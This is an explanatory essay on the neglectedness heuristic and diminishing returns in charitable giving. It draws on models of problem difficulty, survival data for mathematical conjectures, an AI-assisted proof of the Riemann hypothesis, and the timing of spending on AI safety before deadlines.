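People usually fail at a problem while using a particular approach, and that approach may be at fault. In Wu's model, a solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and a flawed one never works. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach produces a breakthrough sooner, on average, if the problem is easy. The solver sees only whether a breakthrough has happened.

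In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of effort if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. As long as nothing succeeds, the best plan is to spend 1.06 units of effort on the first approach, then the same amount on a second, then work on both until the total effort reaches 2.25 units, and then think of a third.

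The probabilities show why the solver goes back to the first approach. When the solver sets it aside, the chance that it is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. While the second approach fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. Difficulty now explains more of the first approach's failure, so the chance that the first approach is valid recovers to 43%. It is still less likely to succeed soon than when the solver set it aside, but the appeal of a completely new approach has fallen by more.

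The hazard rate at the moment of switching is what matters to a donor, and it jumps from 0.52 to 1.05 per unit of effort when the solver turns to the second approach. Total spending is the same just before and just after the switch, so no formula that depends only on z can give both figures. A field that has spent decades on one idea may have a low hazard rate until someone thinks of another, and then a much higher one.

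Wu also finds that a very long failure can make a solver more optimistic about the problem. With a single approach in the example, the chance that the problem is hard peaks at 60% after about 1.1 units, but is back to 50.5% after 5. By then the solver is nearly sure that the approach was flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is not evidence about difficulty. If hard problems are merely slow to solve, the solver therefore never stops thinking of new approaches, even when they wouldn't have started on a problem they knew to be hard. If "hard" means impossible, only a limited number of approaches are worth trying. As in the lognormal table, persistence after a long failure depends mostly on whether the solver thought at the start that the problem might be impossible.

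The doubling of the hazard rate is probably an overestimate for most real fields. In Wu's basic model, every new approach is as promising as the first, but researchers tend to try their best ideas early. The hundredth approach to an old problem may be one that earlier researchers considered and thought unpromising. The model fits better when the new approach uses a method that didn't exist when they were working.

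### Outcomes that may already be settled

A research problem stays unsolved until somebody does the work, but other goals may be reached or missed almost regardless of what a donor does. Forethought gives the example of a campaign for a bill in a city council. If the members are undecided, lobbying them could easily matter. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision that outsiders don't know, lobbying will probably achieve little. A campaigner could reasonably put the chance of passing at 50% in both cases.

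To express the difference, Forethought supposes that the outcome has an objective chance p, and that a unit of effort adds a fixed amount, s, to the logarithm of the odds. The gain in probability from that unit is s·p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain either way. We don't know p, so we have to average over our beliefs about it. Writing p̄ for the mean:

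- Expected gain from a unit of effort = s · (p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p)

The variance of p appears because the average of p² is p̄² plus that variance. If we are sure that p is 50%, the expected gain is 0.25s. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the mean is still 50% but the expected gain is 0.0099s, about 4% as much.

Ignorance about odds behaves much like ignorance about difficulty. Suppose we spread our belief evenly over the logarithm of the odds, from 10,000 to 1 against to 10,000 to 1 in favour. That range is 18.4 wide in natural logarithms, and the expected gain is almost exactly s/18.4, or 0.054s. The expected gain therefore depends on the width of this range in the same way as it depends on the width of the box in Cotton-Barratt's model.

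Forethought applied the model to the chance that humanity, if it survives, achieves a future close to the best possible. Being very unsure of that chance, rather than confident of the same average, lowered the expected effect of working on it by about 60%. The reduction was smaller for work on survival, so survival work looked about twice as promising, relative to work on achieving a near-best future, as it had before. Forethought considers this a modest change given how little anyone knows, and warns that s varies enormously between problems and may depend on p.

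The model does not directly support the neglectedness heuristic. If every unit of effort shifts the odds by the same proportion, others' past spending matters only through its effect on p. A donor who wants to favour neglected goals of this kind has to argue separately that s falls as spending grows, for instance because the most persuadable council members have already heard from someone.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

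Mathematics is one of the few fields where these beliefs can be compared with a record, because a conjecture has a fairly clear starting date and usually a clear end. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, estimated how long conjectures stay open, using a set that the group had collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for conjectures that are still open by counting the years they have lasted so far. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely.

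An earlier study, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), used 144 conjectures and also found a roughly exponential pattern for much of its data, with a rate of 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. The study was a response to Arbesman and Courtland, who had looked at 18 solved problems and estimated a 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, a central question about the limits of computation, by 2024. Nobody did, but that is only weak evidence against a 50% forecast. The larger flaw was that they used only solved problems, so the ones that take longest were the most likely to be missing.

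Taken at face value, an exponential pattern contradicts the rule that the chance of success is inversely proportional to the resources already spent. With a half-life of 117 years, a conjecture has a 0.6% chance of being settled in the next year whether it is 10 years old or 200. If the chance were inversely proportional to the time already spent, it would be 20 times higher for the younger one.

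But the hazard rate per year is the hazard rate per unit of effort times the effort made in that year. With a Pareto belief, this is α times annual effort divided by total effort. If total effort on a typical conjecture grows by a steady percentage each year, this ratio is constant, and so is the chance of a proof each year. One over resources then predicts an exponential pattern in years. Growth of 4% a year would turn Bergal's half-life into an α of 0.15, or about a 10% chance of a proof per doubling of effort. Growth of 1% would give 34% per doubling. Nobody has measured the growth rate for these conjectures, so the agreement with Kwa's baseline at 4% is suggestive at most.

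The data also have problems that remain whatever one assumes about growth. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, that recent solutions are probably easier to remember, and that especially hard problems may become famous for being hard. The 2012 study warns that the conditions under which people pose and solve conjectures have changed too much over time to allow firm conclusions.

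A forecast made in advance avoids some of this. To test Laplace's rule, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (2023) took open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, counting each year since a conjecture was posed as one failed trial. Its dataset, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022), includes the probability that each will be solved by 2027 and by 2032. The list was fixed beforehand, so no conjecture can be added because it was solved. Young conjectures will be the most informative, since the two forecasts differ widely for them. For a 10-year-old conjecture, Laplace's rule gives an 8% chance of a solution in the next year, while Bergal's curve gives 0.6%.

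### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't help us choose between Laplace's rule and a constant half-life. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). After 167 years of failure, Laplace's rule and a half-life of 117 years both give a 0.6% chance of success in the following year. Surviving that long wasn't unusual either, since 37% of conjectures do on Bergal's curve.

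Effort would be a better measure than age, but it is hard to say how much effort had gone into the problem. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, published about six months before the proof, reported that almost nobody worked on the problem, though almost everyone admired it. James Maynard of Oxford, who had helped make the biggest advance on it in decades, had no good idea how to start. The problem, though old and celebrated, may therefore have been fairly neglected for most of its history.

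It is even harder to say how much effort the AI added. Suppose α is 0.15. If the AI put in nine times as much effort as people had before, total effort rose tenfold, and the chance of success was 29%. If it added only 1%, the chance was 0.15%. Depending on how much effort the AI added, the proof could be an ordinary result of logarithmic returns or a strong sign that something other than the amount of effort had changed.

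There is some evidence that the approach mattered. Earlier in 2026, Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American reported that it tried 650 ideas that didn't work, and Maynard saw "no pathway" from its methods to a proof. The attempt did improve a related result, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. The successful proof followed a different route. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Stepanov, which had settled an analogous question in another setting. He credits the advance to combining two quite different ideas, one of them new. The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The episode resembles Wu's model, in which a solver returns to an old approach after others have failed and the hazard rate jumps with a new idea. But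 every successful proof uses some approach that worked, so the resemblance is weak support for the model.

The case does count against treating a problem as much harder because experts have no plan of attack. Experts had none here, and forecasters took that seriously. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Kwa and Cotton-Barratt consider the lack of any way to start a reason to score a problem far below the usual range of tractability, but in this case that reason disappeared within a few months.

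One case can't show how often this happens. To estimate that, someone would have to list the problems that experts called hopeless at a given date and count how many were later solved. The proof also doesn't show that working on the hypothesis was a good use of the next unit of effort in 1950 or 2000, since even a problem with a 0.1% chance of success in each doubling of effort is sometimes solved.

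The proof also came during a run of others. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven million-dollar Millennium problems, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. When new methods improve the odds on hundreds of problems together, each problem's own record of failure becomes a poor guide to its chances. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, traders on prediction markets raised the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he also thought that 5% had been too low. Nobody had learned anything new about P versus NP itself, but they had learned that decades of failure with the old methods were weaker evidence about the new ones than they had assumed.

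## Single breakthroughs, gradual progress and increasing returns

For a single all-or-nothing problem like the Riemann hypothesis, "logarithmic returns" describes a forecast of the chance of success. For a whole field, such as number theory, it instead describes a historical record in which the total benefits of the field's results grow logarithmically with the effort spent on them. The claim about fields involves no probabilities, and it is stronger because history can contradict it.

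Cotton-Barratt calls this claim the "law of logarithmic returns". It applies to areas with many different one-off problems, which could include the successive improvements in an industry as well as research. The argument makes three assumptions about the problems:

- Their difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable.
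- No problem is worth far more than the next most valuable one.

The last assumption excludes fields where one discovery accounts for most of the benefit. Returns in such a field would jump when the discovery was made, so Cotton-Barratt would treat the field more like a single problem of unknown difficulty.

### Three orders of work

The curve also depends on the order in which people solve the problems. Suppose they know how hard each one is and start with the easiest. If the difficulties are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, there are as many problems that take 10 to 100 units of work as problems that take 100 to 1,000. The two groups produce the same total benefit, but the harder group takes ten times as much work. Each tenfold increase in total resources therefore adds roughly the same benefit.

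People who also know what each solution is worth would start with the problem that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost. These ratios also span several orders of magnitude, so a similar argument applies, as long as benefits vary less than costs. People who know nothing about the problems might divide their resources equally and work on all of them in parallel. They would still solve the easiest first, but at any moment much of their effort would have gone into problems they hadn't yet solved.

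Real fields lie between full knowledge and complete ignorance, so Cotton-Barratt compares the two extremes. One example has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit of work, and each one after that takes 5% more than the one before, up to 125 units for the last. Because the problems are equally valuable, starting with the easiest also means starting with the one that has the best ratio of benefit to work.

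| Resources spent | Solved, easiest first | Cost of the next solution | Solved, all in parallel | Cost of the next solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

If returns were exactly logarithmic, the marginal return would fall by a factor of 5 between 200 and 1,000 units. It falls by a factor of 4.5 when people work on the easiest problems first, and by just under 4 when they work on the problems in parallel. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return from parallel work falls by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve. With 200 problems instead of 100, so that the difficulties extend much further, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

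Returns fall more slowly when a field works on its problems in parallel because it is running out of problems and can concentrate on the few that remain. Cotton-Barratt suspects this is mostly an artefact of the model. Fields usually raise new questions as they answer old ones, although the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, may be an exception. That seems right, but if some of the new questions are easy, returns will still fall more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts.

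People in a field may also choose their work badly. One critic of the ITN framework found that only 4 of the 76 charities on Wikipedia's list of UK-based animal charities appeared to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists consider by far the most important near-term problem in that area. When most of the money has gone to weaker opportunities, the best ones may still be available, and a donor who can identify them will do much better than one would expect from the field's total spending.

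### Other exponents

The logarithm comes from the even spread of difficulties, so a different spread gives a different curve. Suppose that the number of problems with difficulty close to c is proportional to c^(−a), that all are equally valuable, and that people solve the easiest first.

1. The cost of solving every problem up to difficulty c is the sum of c × c^(−a). For a below 2, this is proportional to c^(2−a) once c is well above the easiest difficulty.
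2. After spending R, the field has therefore reached problems whose difficulty is proportional to R^(1/(2−a)).
3. One more unit of work solves 1/c of the next problem, so:

- Marginal return is proportional to R^(−1/(2−a))

| a | Problems in each tenfold range of difficulty, compared with the range below | Marginal return falls as | Fall when resources rise 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times as many | 1/√R | 10-fold |
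| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 1/R^(2/3) | 22-fold |
| 1 | the same number | 1/R | 100-fold |
| 1.5 | a third as many | 1/R² | 10,000-fold |

The marginal return is proportional to one over resources only when *a* = 1. If hard problems greatly outnumber easy ones, a field with a hundredth of the money has perhaps ten times the marginal return. If hard problems are scarcer, the neglected field's advantage is larger than the heuristic implies, but total benefits also approach a ceiling. A donor can't easily tell which case applies, because measuring *a* would mean counting unsolved problems by difficulty.

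The exponent also changes if a problem's difficulty and value are related. With a = 1, marginal returns fall only as 1/√R if value is proportional to the square root of difficulty, and as 1/R^(1.5) if value is inversely proportional to it. In the second case the simplest breakthroughs are the most valuable, which Cotton-Barratt says is sometimes true.

A later derivation starts from all possible uses of money instead of from problems. It ranks them by the good done per dollar and assumes that donors fund the best first. If the amount donors could spend on uses above a given standard of good per dollar follows a power law in that standard, marginal returns fall as R^(−η), where R is the total spent and η is a constant. When η is 1, returns are logarithmic, so halving the standard doubles the amount donors can spend.

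In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) modelled GiveWell's opportunities with an η of 0.375. At that value, halving the minimum acceptable marginal return makes room for more than six times as much money. Doubling the money lowers the marginal return by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns, and a hundredfold increase divides it by less than six. Open Philanthropy expected returns to research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic because that work depends more on people, whereas GiveWell's top charities mostly deliver goods that are easy to supply in larger quantities. But this was a starting assumption, and Open Philanthropy said it had no equally good model for causes outside GiveWell's recommendations.

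Cotton-Barratt made a similar distinction when discussing the derivation. The log-uniform model still seemed attractive to him for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. But he thought opportunities to fund research might follow something more like a power law, since there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, especially once a funder advertises that it is willing to pay.

Another model treats research as a search in which people generate many ideas and use only the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it, which is slightly worse than logarithmic growth. But if the chance that an idea exceeds quality q falls as 1/q², the best of 10,000 is ten times as good as the best of 100, and marginal returns fall only as 1/√R. This requires people to recognise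 an exceptional idea when they have one, and a field in which a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Cotton-Barratt's law leaves out fields of this kind.

Some people doubt that returns in small fields fall noticeably. Effective Altruism Concepts' *diminishing returns* cites Michael Dickens's 2016 argument that neither animal advocacy nor work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) showed detectable diminishing returns. Progress in both is so hard to measure that even a halving of marginal returns could go unnoticed, so the lack of a detectable decline is weak evidence that returns were constant.

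### Whether all effort towards a breakthrough counts equally

The critic who counted the animal charities also argues that if a breakthrough requires a fixed amount of work, every hour of that work is equally valuable, because someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones. Diminishing returns would then be largely irrelevant to vaccines, fusion or any other problem where the value comes only at the end.

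This is correct when the total cost is known, and past spending can then count in a problem's favour. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and is worth $2 billion when complete. At the start, each dollar buys $2 of benefit. If others have already spent $900 million, a donor who pays the remaining $100 million gets the whole $2 billion of benefit, or $20 per dollar. So the least neglected of several such projects is the best one to fund.

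When the total is unknown, the equal value of all the work no longer helps the older problem. The first unit of work is necessary however hard the problem is, but the 1,000th is necessary only if nobody succeeds sooner. And if the problem does turn out to need more than 1,000 units, each of them gets a smaller share of the credit. With D spread evenly over the logarithmic scale up to y, and V for the value of a solution, the expected share of the next unit after z units have failed is the average of V/D over the difficulties that remain:

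- Expected share = V × (1/z − 1/y) / ln(y/z)

In the running example, where y is 1,000,000, this is 0.0011V at z = 100 and 0.0000039V at z = 100,000. The share falls about 280-fold, slightly more than the 250-fold fall in the hazard rate. The critic's premise is therefore compatible with the heuristic, and to reach the critic's conclusion a donor also has to know roughly how much work the problem needs.

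People recruiting others to a cause can make a similar mistake by treating a best guess about D as a fact. The 2024 essay that warns against point estimates of difficulty describes a common appeal in which recruiters argue that the world is not on track to solve a problem, that a focused push would probably solve it, and that nearly the whole value of a solution therefore depends on joining the push.

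Suppose that in the running example the world has spent 1,000 units without success, and a push would add 20% to that. The push's chance of solving the problem is ln(1.2)/ln(1,000), or 2.6%. If a unit is $1 million and a solution is worth $10 billion, the push costs $200 million and has an expected benefit of about $264 million. The push is worth making, but its supporters should expect it to fail. The essay calls this attitude "moderate fatalism" and acknowledges that people seldom make the mistake as explicitly as in the appeal.

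### Fixed costs, majorities, networks and learning

Feng questions whether returns always diminish. Feng expects them to do so when work is made up of independent pieces, as with bednets. In other kinds of work, one person's contribution makes the next person's more valuable. Total benefits might then follow an S-shaped curve, with slow early progress, then rapid growth, and diminishing returns only at the end.

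Fixed costs are the simplest reason for a slow start. Suppose it costs $1 million to set up the first organisation in a field, and every dollar after that does $3 of good. A grant of $100,000 achieves nothing by itself, while a grant of $5 million does $12 million of good. In the discussion of saulius's essay on causes that are too neglected, one reader suggested scoring neglectedness for the amount a donor is prepared to invest, instead of for one extra dollar. Another thought that set-up costs belonged under tractability, and saulius agreed. But in practice, a donor may give an untouched field a typical tractability score and then add a very high neglectedness score.

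Returns can also increase when success requires a majority. Suppose a referendum campaign expects 40% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 5 points. One more point of support raises its chance of winning from 2.3% to 3.6%. For a campaign that expects 49%, the same point raises the chance from 42% to 50%, a gain six times as large. A donor should therefore prefer the better-supported campaign unless an extra point costs more than six times as much there, as it might if the campaign has already won over the voters who were easiest to persuade.

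Each new member of a network can connect with everyone already in it. A newcomer to a network of 1,000 people has ten times as many possible contacts as a newcomer to one of 100. If all contacts are equally valuable, the network's total value grows as the square of its membership. But people usually value some contacts much more than others. If the best contact is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, the newcomer gains 7.5 in the larger network and 5.2 in the smaller one. Returns still increase, but so slowly that size hardly matters when choosing between the two networks.

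Money can also make people more productive. Someone at 80,000 Hours suggested treating a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times talent. If benefits are proportional to effective resources, quadrupling the funding doubles what one more researcher adds. If benefits are logarithmic in effective resources, funding makes no difference to what the researcher adds, because the logarithm splits funding and talent into separate terms. A person choosing a career would then look only at how many people work in the field.

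Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng thinks solar is at the start of its rapid growth, when more investment lowers costs and pays for the grid storage and charging stations that make additional panels more useful. Feng thinks it would be a mistake to follow the heuristic and direct money to technologies that attract less investment, such as geothermal power.

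The 7% figure shows that solar has room to grow, but not that the next dollar will do more good than the last. Learning alone suggests that it will do less. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the unit cost by a fixed percentage, so one more panel lowers costs by a thousandth as much, in percentage terms, after a million panels as after a thousand. A tiny percentage of a huge future market can still be a large saving, so solar may be the better investment. But if geothermal power could eventually have an equally large market, we would learn more per unit built from the early plants. Feng's case is stronger for storage and charging, where different investments depend on one another.

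Feng makes the same argument about alternative proteins, such as plant-based and cultivated meat, for which advocates have helped secure more than $2 billion of public funding. Feng believes the field has not yet reached its tipping point, and that donors who leave it because it looks crowded could delay when alternative proteins start to replace animal products. This is a reason to give now only if a donor has some idea of where the tipping point is.

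### Rising in places, falling in expectation

The usual reply to these examples is that returns can increase over part of a curve and still diminish in expectation, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of an all-or-nothing problem.

The same is true of any S-shaped curve if we don't know its scale. Suppose that spending z brings a benefit of V × g(z/s), where g rises from 0 to 1 in any way at all and s is the unknown scale of the problem. Doubling z has the same effect as halving s. If our belief about s is a box of width w on the logarithmic scale, halving s moves the whole box down by one doubling without changing its shape. For spending well inside the box, the expected gain is therefore the same for every doubling, and:

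- Expected marginal return = V/(zw)

This is the formula for an all-or-nothing problem. It does not depend on the shape of g, so even a curve with a long stretch of increasing returns gives logarithmic returns in expectation.

How much this helps the heuristic depends on how precisely the donor knows each problem's scale. For example, two equally important problems might both follow the S-shaped curve g(t) = t²/(1 + t²), where t is z/s, one with $10 million in funding and the other with $100 million. The next dollar does about ten times as much good on the *less* neglected problem if both are known to have a scale of $1 billion, but about ten times as much on the more neglected one if the scale of each could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion.

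The reply is therefore strong for research whose difficulty nobody can estimate but weak for a referendum, where everyone knows how many votes make a majority. Solar power is closer to the referendum, because investors have decades of data on its costs. Alternative proteins are somewhere in between.

Uncertainty about other people's giving can also smooth a curve. Suppose a charity can order bednets only in batches of 1,000. If its other income is equally likely to leave it at any point between two orders, a donation that pays for ten nets has about a 1% chance of completing a batch. The expected result is ten nets, as if the charity could buy them one at a time. This works for a small donor to a large charity, but not for the only funder of a new organisation, who knows exactly how much money it has.

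80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problems, and might hold only at very small scales within a problem. Oehlsen similarly says that Open Philanthropy's work on global health and wellbeing assumes most causes have diminishing returns to funding, especially when the money comes from a single source. Neither view rules out low returns to the first money spent on a problem. That possibility matters most to the donors who follow the heuristic furthest, because they look for fields where nobody has yet paid the fixed costs.

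In such fields, a donor has to compare whole grants rather than give each dollar to whichever cause currently has the highest marginal return. This means estimating what a project could achieve if it went well, how much money it would need for a good chance of doing so, and how likely it would be to succeed with that amount. Suppose a donor with $5 million finds five untouched fields, each with the $1 million set-up cost described above. Dividing the money equally would set up five organisations but leave them nothing to spend after that, while giving it all to one would do $12 million of good.

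## Growing fields, deadlines and rising requirements

How neglected a field is can also depend on future spending. A donor who gives today joins everyone who has already given and everyone who will give before the problem is solved, but the usual definitions count only present resources. The wiki entry *Neglectedness* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, defines the term as the resources "currently allocated" to a problem.

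Grunewald (2022), in *About the neglectedness of longtermism and future work*, argues that long-run problems look more neglected than they are because people compare the total risk of human extinction over a century or more with a single year's work. For example, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* points out that the body responsible for the ban on biological weapons has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Grunewald accepts such figures but notes that they leave out all the work people will do later.

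To illustrate the mistake, Grunewald imagines parents who care equally about all their descendants. They consider paying for a distant descendant's university education instead of their daughter Nadja's. Their reason is that Nadja already gets a lot of support and nobody is doing anything for the descendant, but the descendant will have parents too.

Counting all future spending would be the opposite mistake, because some of it may come too late to matter. How much of it to count depends on what an extra dollar would change.

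### When others are also paying

If a problem has no deadline and other people will keep working on it, an extra dollar mostly brings the solution forward. In Cotton-Barratt's model, it does so by one year divided by the field's annual spending when the solution is found. If the field is spending $5 billion a year at that point, an extra $5 billion at any earlier date would have brought the solution forward by a year, so one extra dollar brings it forward by a five-billionth of a year.

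The model assumes that other funders don't react to the extra dollar, and that their annual spending, now R0, grows at a steady rate f. Total spending z then grows at f too, so it covers an equal slice of the logarithmic scale every year. If the log-uniform prior runs from z to y, and p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y, the chance of success is the same each year. With B for the benefit of having the solution a year earlier:

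- Chance of success in any one year ≈ p·f/ln(y/z)
- Value of the extra dollar if success comes in year n ≈ B/(R0·(1+f)^n)

To get the expected value, multiply these for each year and add up the results. The terms 1/(1+f)^n add up to about 1/f, which cancels the f in the first line:

- Expected value of the extra dollar ≈ B·p/(R0·ln(y/z))

Faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also means that a dollar saves less time, and the two effects cancel.

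With B and R0 in billions of dollars, this formula gives the $22 per dollar in Cotton-Barratt's fusion example as 1,000 × 0.5 / (5 × 4.6). Most of the $22 comes from unlikely early successes. If spending grows at 5% a year, the chance of success is about 0.5% each year. The extra dollar would be worth $200 if a solution came this year, but only $20 if it came in 47 years, when annual spending would be ten times as high. About half of the $22 comes from the next 14 years, although the chance of a solution in that time is less than 8%.

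These figures assume that a year of fusion power has the same present value whenever it comes, which might be true if the benefit grows with the economy. If the benefit stayed fixed, discounting it at 3% a year would reduce the $22 to about $14.

The extra dollar also has a smaller benefit, which is that once the field finds the solution, it will have saved someone else a dollar that they can spend on something else. If their other projects are 80% as good as the donor's, this adds about 14 cents in the fusion example, at 5% growth and 3% interest. Cotton-Barratt expects this benefit to matter more for problems that are close to a solution, but rarely to change the answer by more than a factor of 2.

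In this model, the neglectedness of a problem is one over *annual* spending. For a single funder deciding whether to spend now or next year, it was one over total spending to date. The two measures give the same ranking if all fields grow at the same rate, because total spending (z) is roughly annual spending divided by the growth rate (R0/f). But suppose two fields have each spent $1 billion so far, and one grows at 5% a year and the other at 10%. The faster-growing field is spending about twice as much this year, so an extra dollar does about half as much good there.

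### When the solution has a deadline

When people need a solution by a certain date, bringing it forward by a few days is worthless unless that makes the difference between meeting the deadline and missing it. An extra dollar therefore matters only if it changes whether the deadline is met. For this reason, *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) takes the marginal chance of success to be inversely proportional to the total resources spent by the deadline.

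Suppose a field has spent $1 billion so far, its total doubles every two years, and the deadline is in six years. By then the total will be $8 billion. An extra dollar today raises that to $8,000,000,001, which changes the outcome only if the problem's difficulty lies between those two totals. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of that is an eighth of what a donor would calculate from the $1 billion already spent.

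We can compare this field with a steadier one that has spent $4 billion and will add $100 million a year. If solutions to the two problems are equally valuable and we are equally uncertain about their difficulty, each way of counting resources gives a different comparison:

| Resources counted | Growing field | Steady field | Where a dollar appears to do more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending to date | $1 billion | $4 billion | Growing field, by 4 times |
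| Spending over the coming year | $410 million | $100 million | Steady field, by 4 times |
| Total by the deadline | $8 billion | $4.6 billion | Steady field, by 1.7 times |

Because the deadline is six years away, the last row is the right one to use. The donor needs only a rough spending forecast to see that the first row is misleading, since the growing field would overtake the steady one even if its total reached only $5 billion.

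A dollar that only adds to the total is also worth no more today than just before the deadline. The donor could invest it at 5% for six years and give $1.34 instead. Early research may even be worth less than late research, because people know less at that point about what will be useful. Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to making AI safe may later learn that the approach was wrong, other researchers would have done the work anyway, or some other risk mattered more. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

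Grunewald suggests projecting both the risk and the spending over the whole period, or estimating the good done by the next dollar directly. Direct estimates also have to allow for later work. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Grunewald takes the 1% to cover only catastrophes that nobody else would have averted later. That is the right quantity, but it is hard to guess. For an asteroid deflection system, for example, it seems easier to estimate separately how well it would work and how likely people are to build a similar one later.

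### What makes early money worth more

Later money can't always replace early money. Ord compares research to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to be in place before work on the next can start. Suppose the growing field's problem has three stages that take two years each, and only the first is of unknown difficulty. Money for that stage has to arrive within two years, by which time total spending will have reached $2 billion. An early dollar spent on that stage is worth half of the naive figure based on spending to date, instead of an eighth.

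Ord is less certain about this factor than about any other he discusses. The examples he knows from business suggest starting only a couple of years ahead. The factor seems a reason to spread the money over the period before a deadline, but a weak reason to spend most of it decades early.

Early work can also change how much others do later, or what they work on. Ord's examples are finding a better direction for a field, and training and recruiting people to work in it. An hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Ord's book *The Precipice* took years to produce results, and he says many people who work on the largest risks have told him the book led them to that work.

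Cotton-Barratt's report models this effect by assuming that growth comes from the work a field has already done, so making the total 1% larger today also makes it 1% larger at the deadline. In the example, an extra dollar today would become $8 by the deadline. Each of those dollars is worth an eighth of the naive figure, so together they are worth the full figure. More generally, if a dollar leads others to add m dollars by the deadline, it is worth (1 + m)/8 of the naive figure. A donor who measures neglectedness by spending to date for a problem with a deadline is in effect assuming that m is 7.

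*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete line of alignment research could be useful if AI systems later take over much of the research, because people could direct those systems to continue it. Without that start, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. Starting early only helps if people can hand the work over before they need the solution, and if the direction turns out to be good.

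A third reason to spend early is that the deadline might come soon. If it is one year away, the growing field will have spent $1.4 billion by then, and an extra dollar is worth 71% of the naive figure. At six years it is worth 12.5%, and at twelve years 1.6%. A donor who thinks these three dates are equally likely should average the values, which gives 28%, more than twice the value for the middle date. More than four fifths of that average comes from the one-year case. A donor who planned only for the most likely date, or the average one, would miss most of the value of acting now.

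Solving the problem sooner is useful again if nobody knows when the deadline will be, because the deadline might fall between the new solution date and the old one.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI safety in 2015, comparing work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years away. In the version where today's work doesn't affect later work, the value of work on the early case, relative to the late one, is the product of three ratios. The figures are median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

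- The early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Work done then would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because people could see more clearly what it would need.
- The late case would receive 10 times as much work in total before the deadline.

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case, even though the early case was much less likely. In the version where today's work makes the field grow, work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

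These results depend on a few people's guesses. Only five people estimated the ratio of total work, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the first version would make early work between half and ten times as valuable as late work. Still, the report does show that an unlikely case can deserve a large share of the work if little time remains to prepare for it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) agrees that early deadlines are more neglected but gives more weight to the growth in money, researchers and knowledge that a longer wait would allow. Effective altruism, for example, has grown by 10–25% a year. Forethought considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For preventing AI systems from taking control, it tentatively suggests that people who can do useful research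 immediately should focus on the earliest date and that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before 2027, because new organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train. A donor who counted only dollars would miss this difference between money and experienced researchers.

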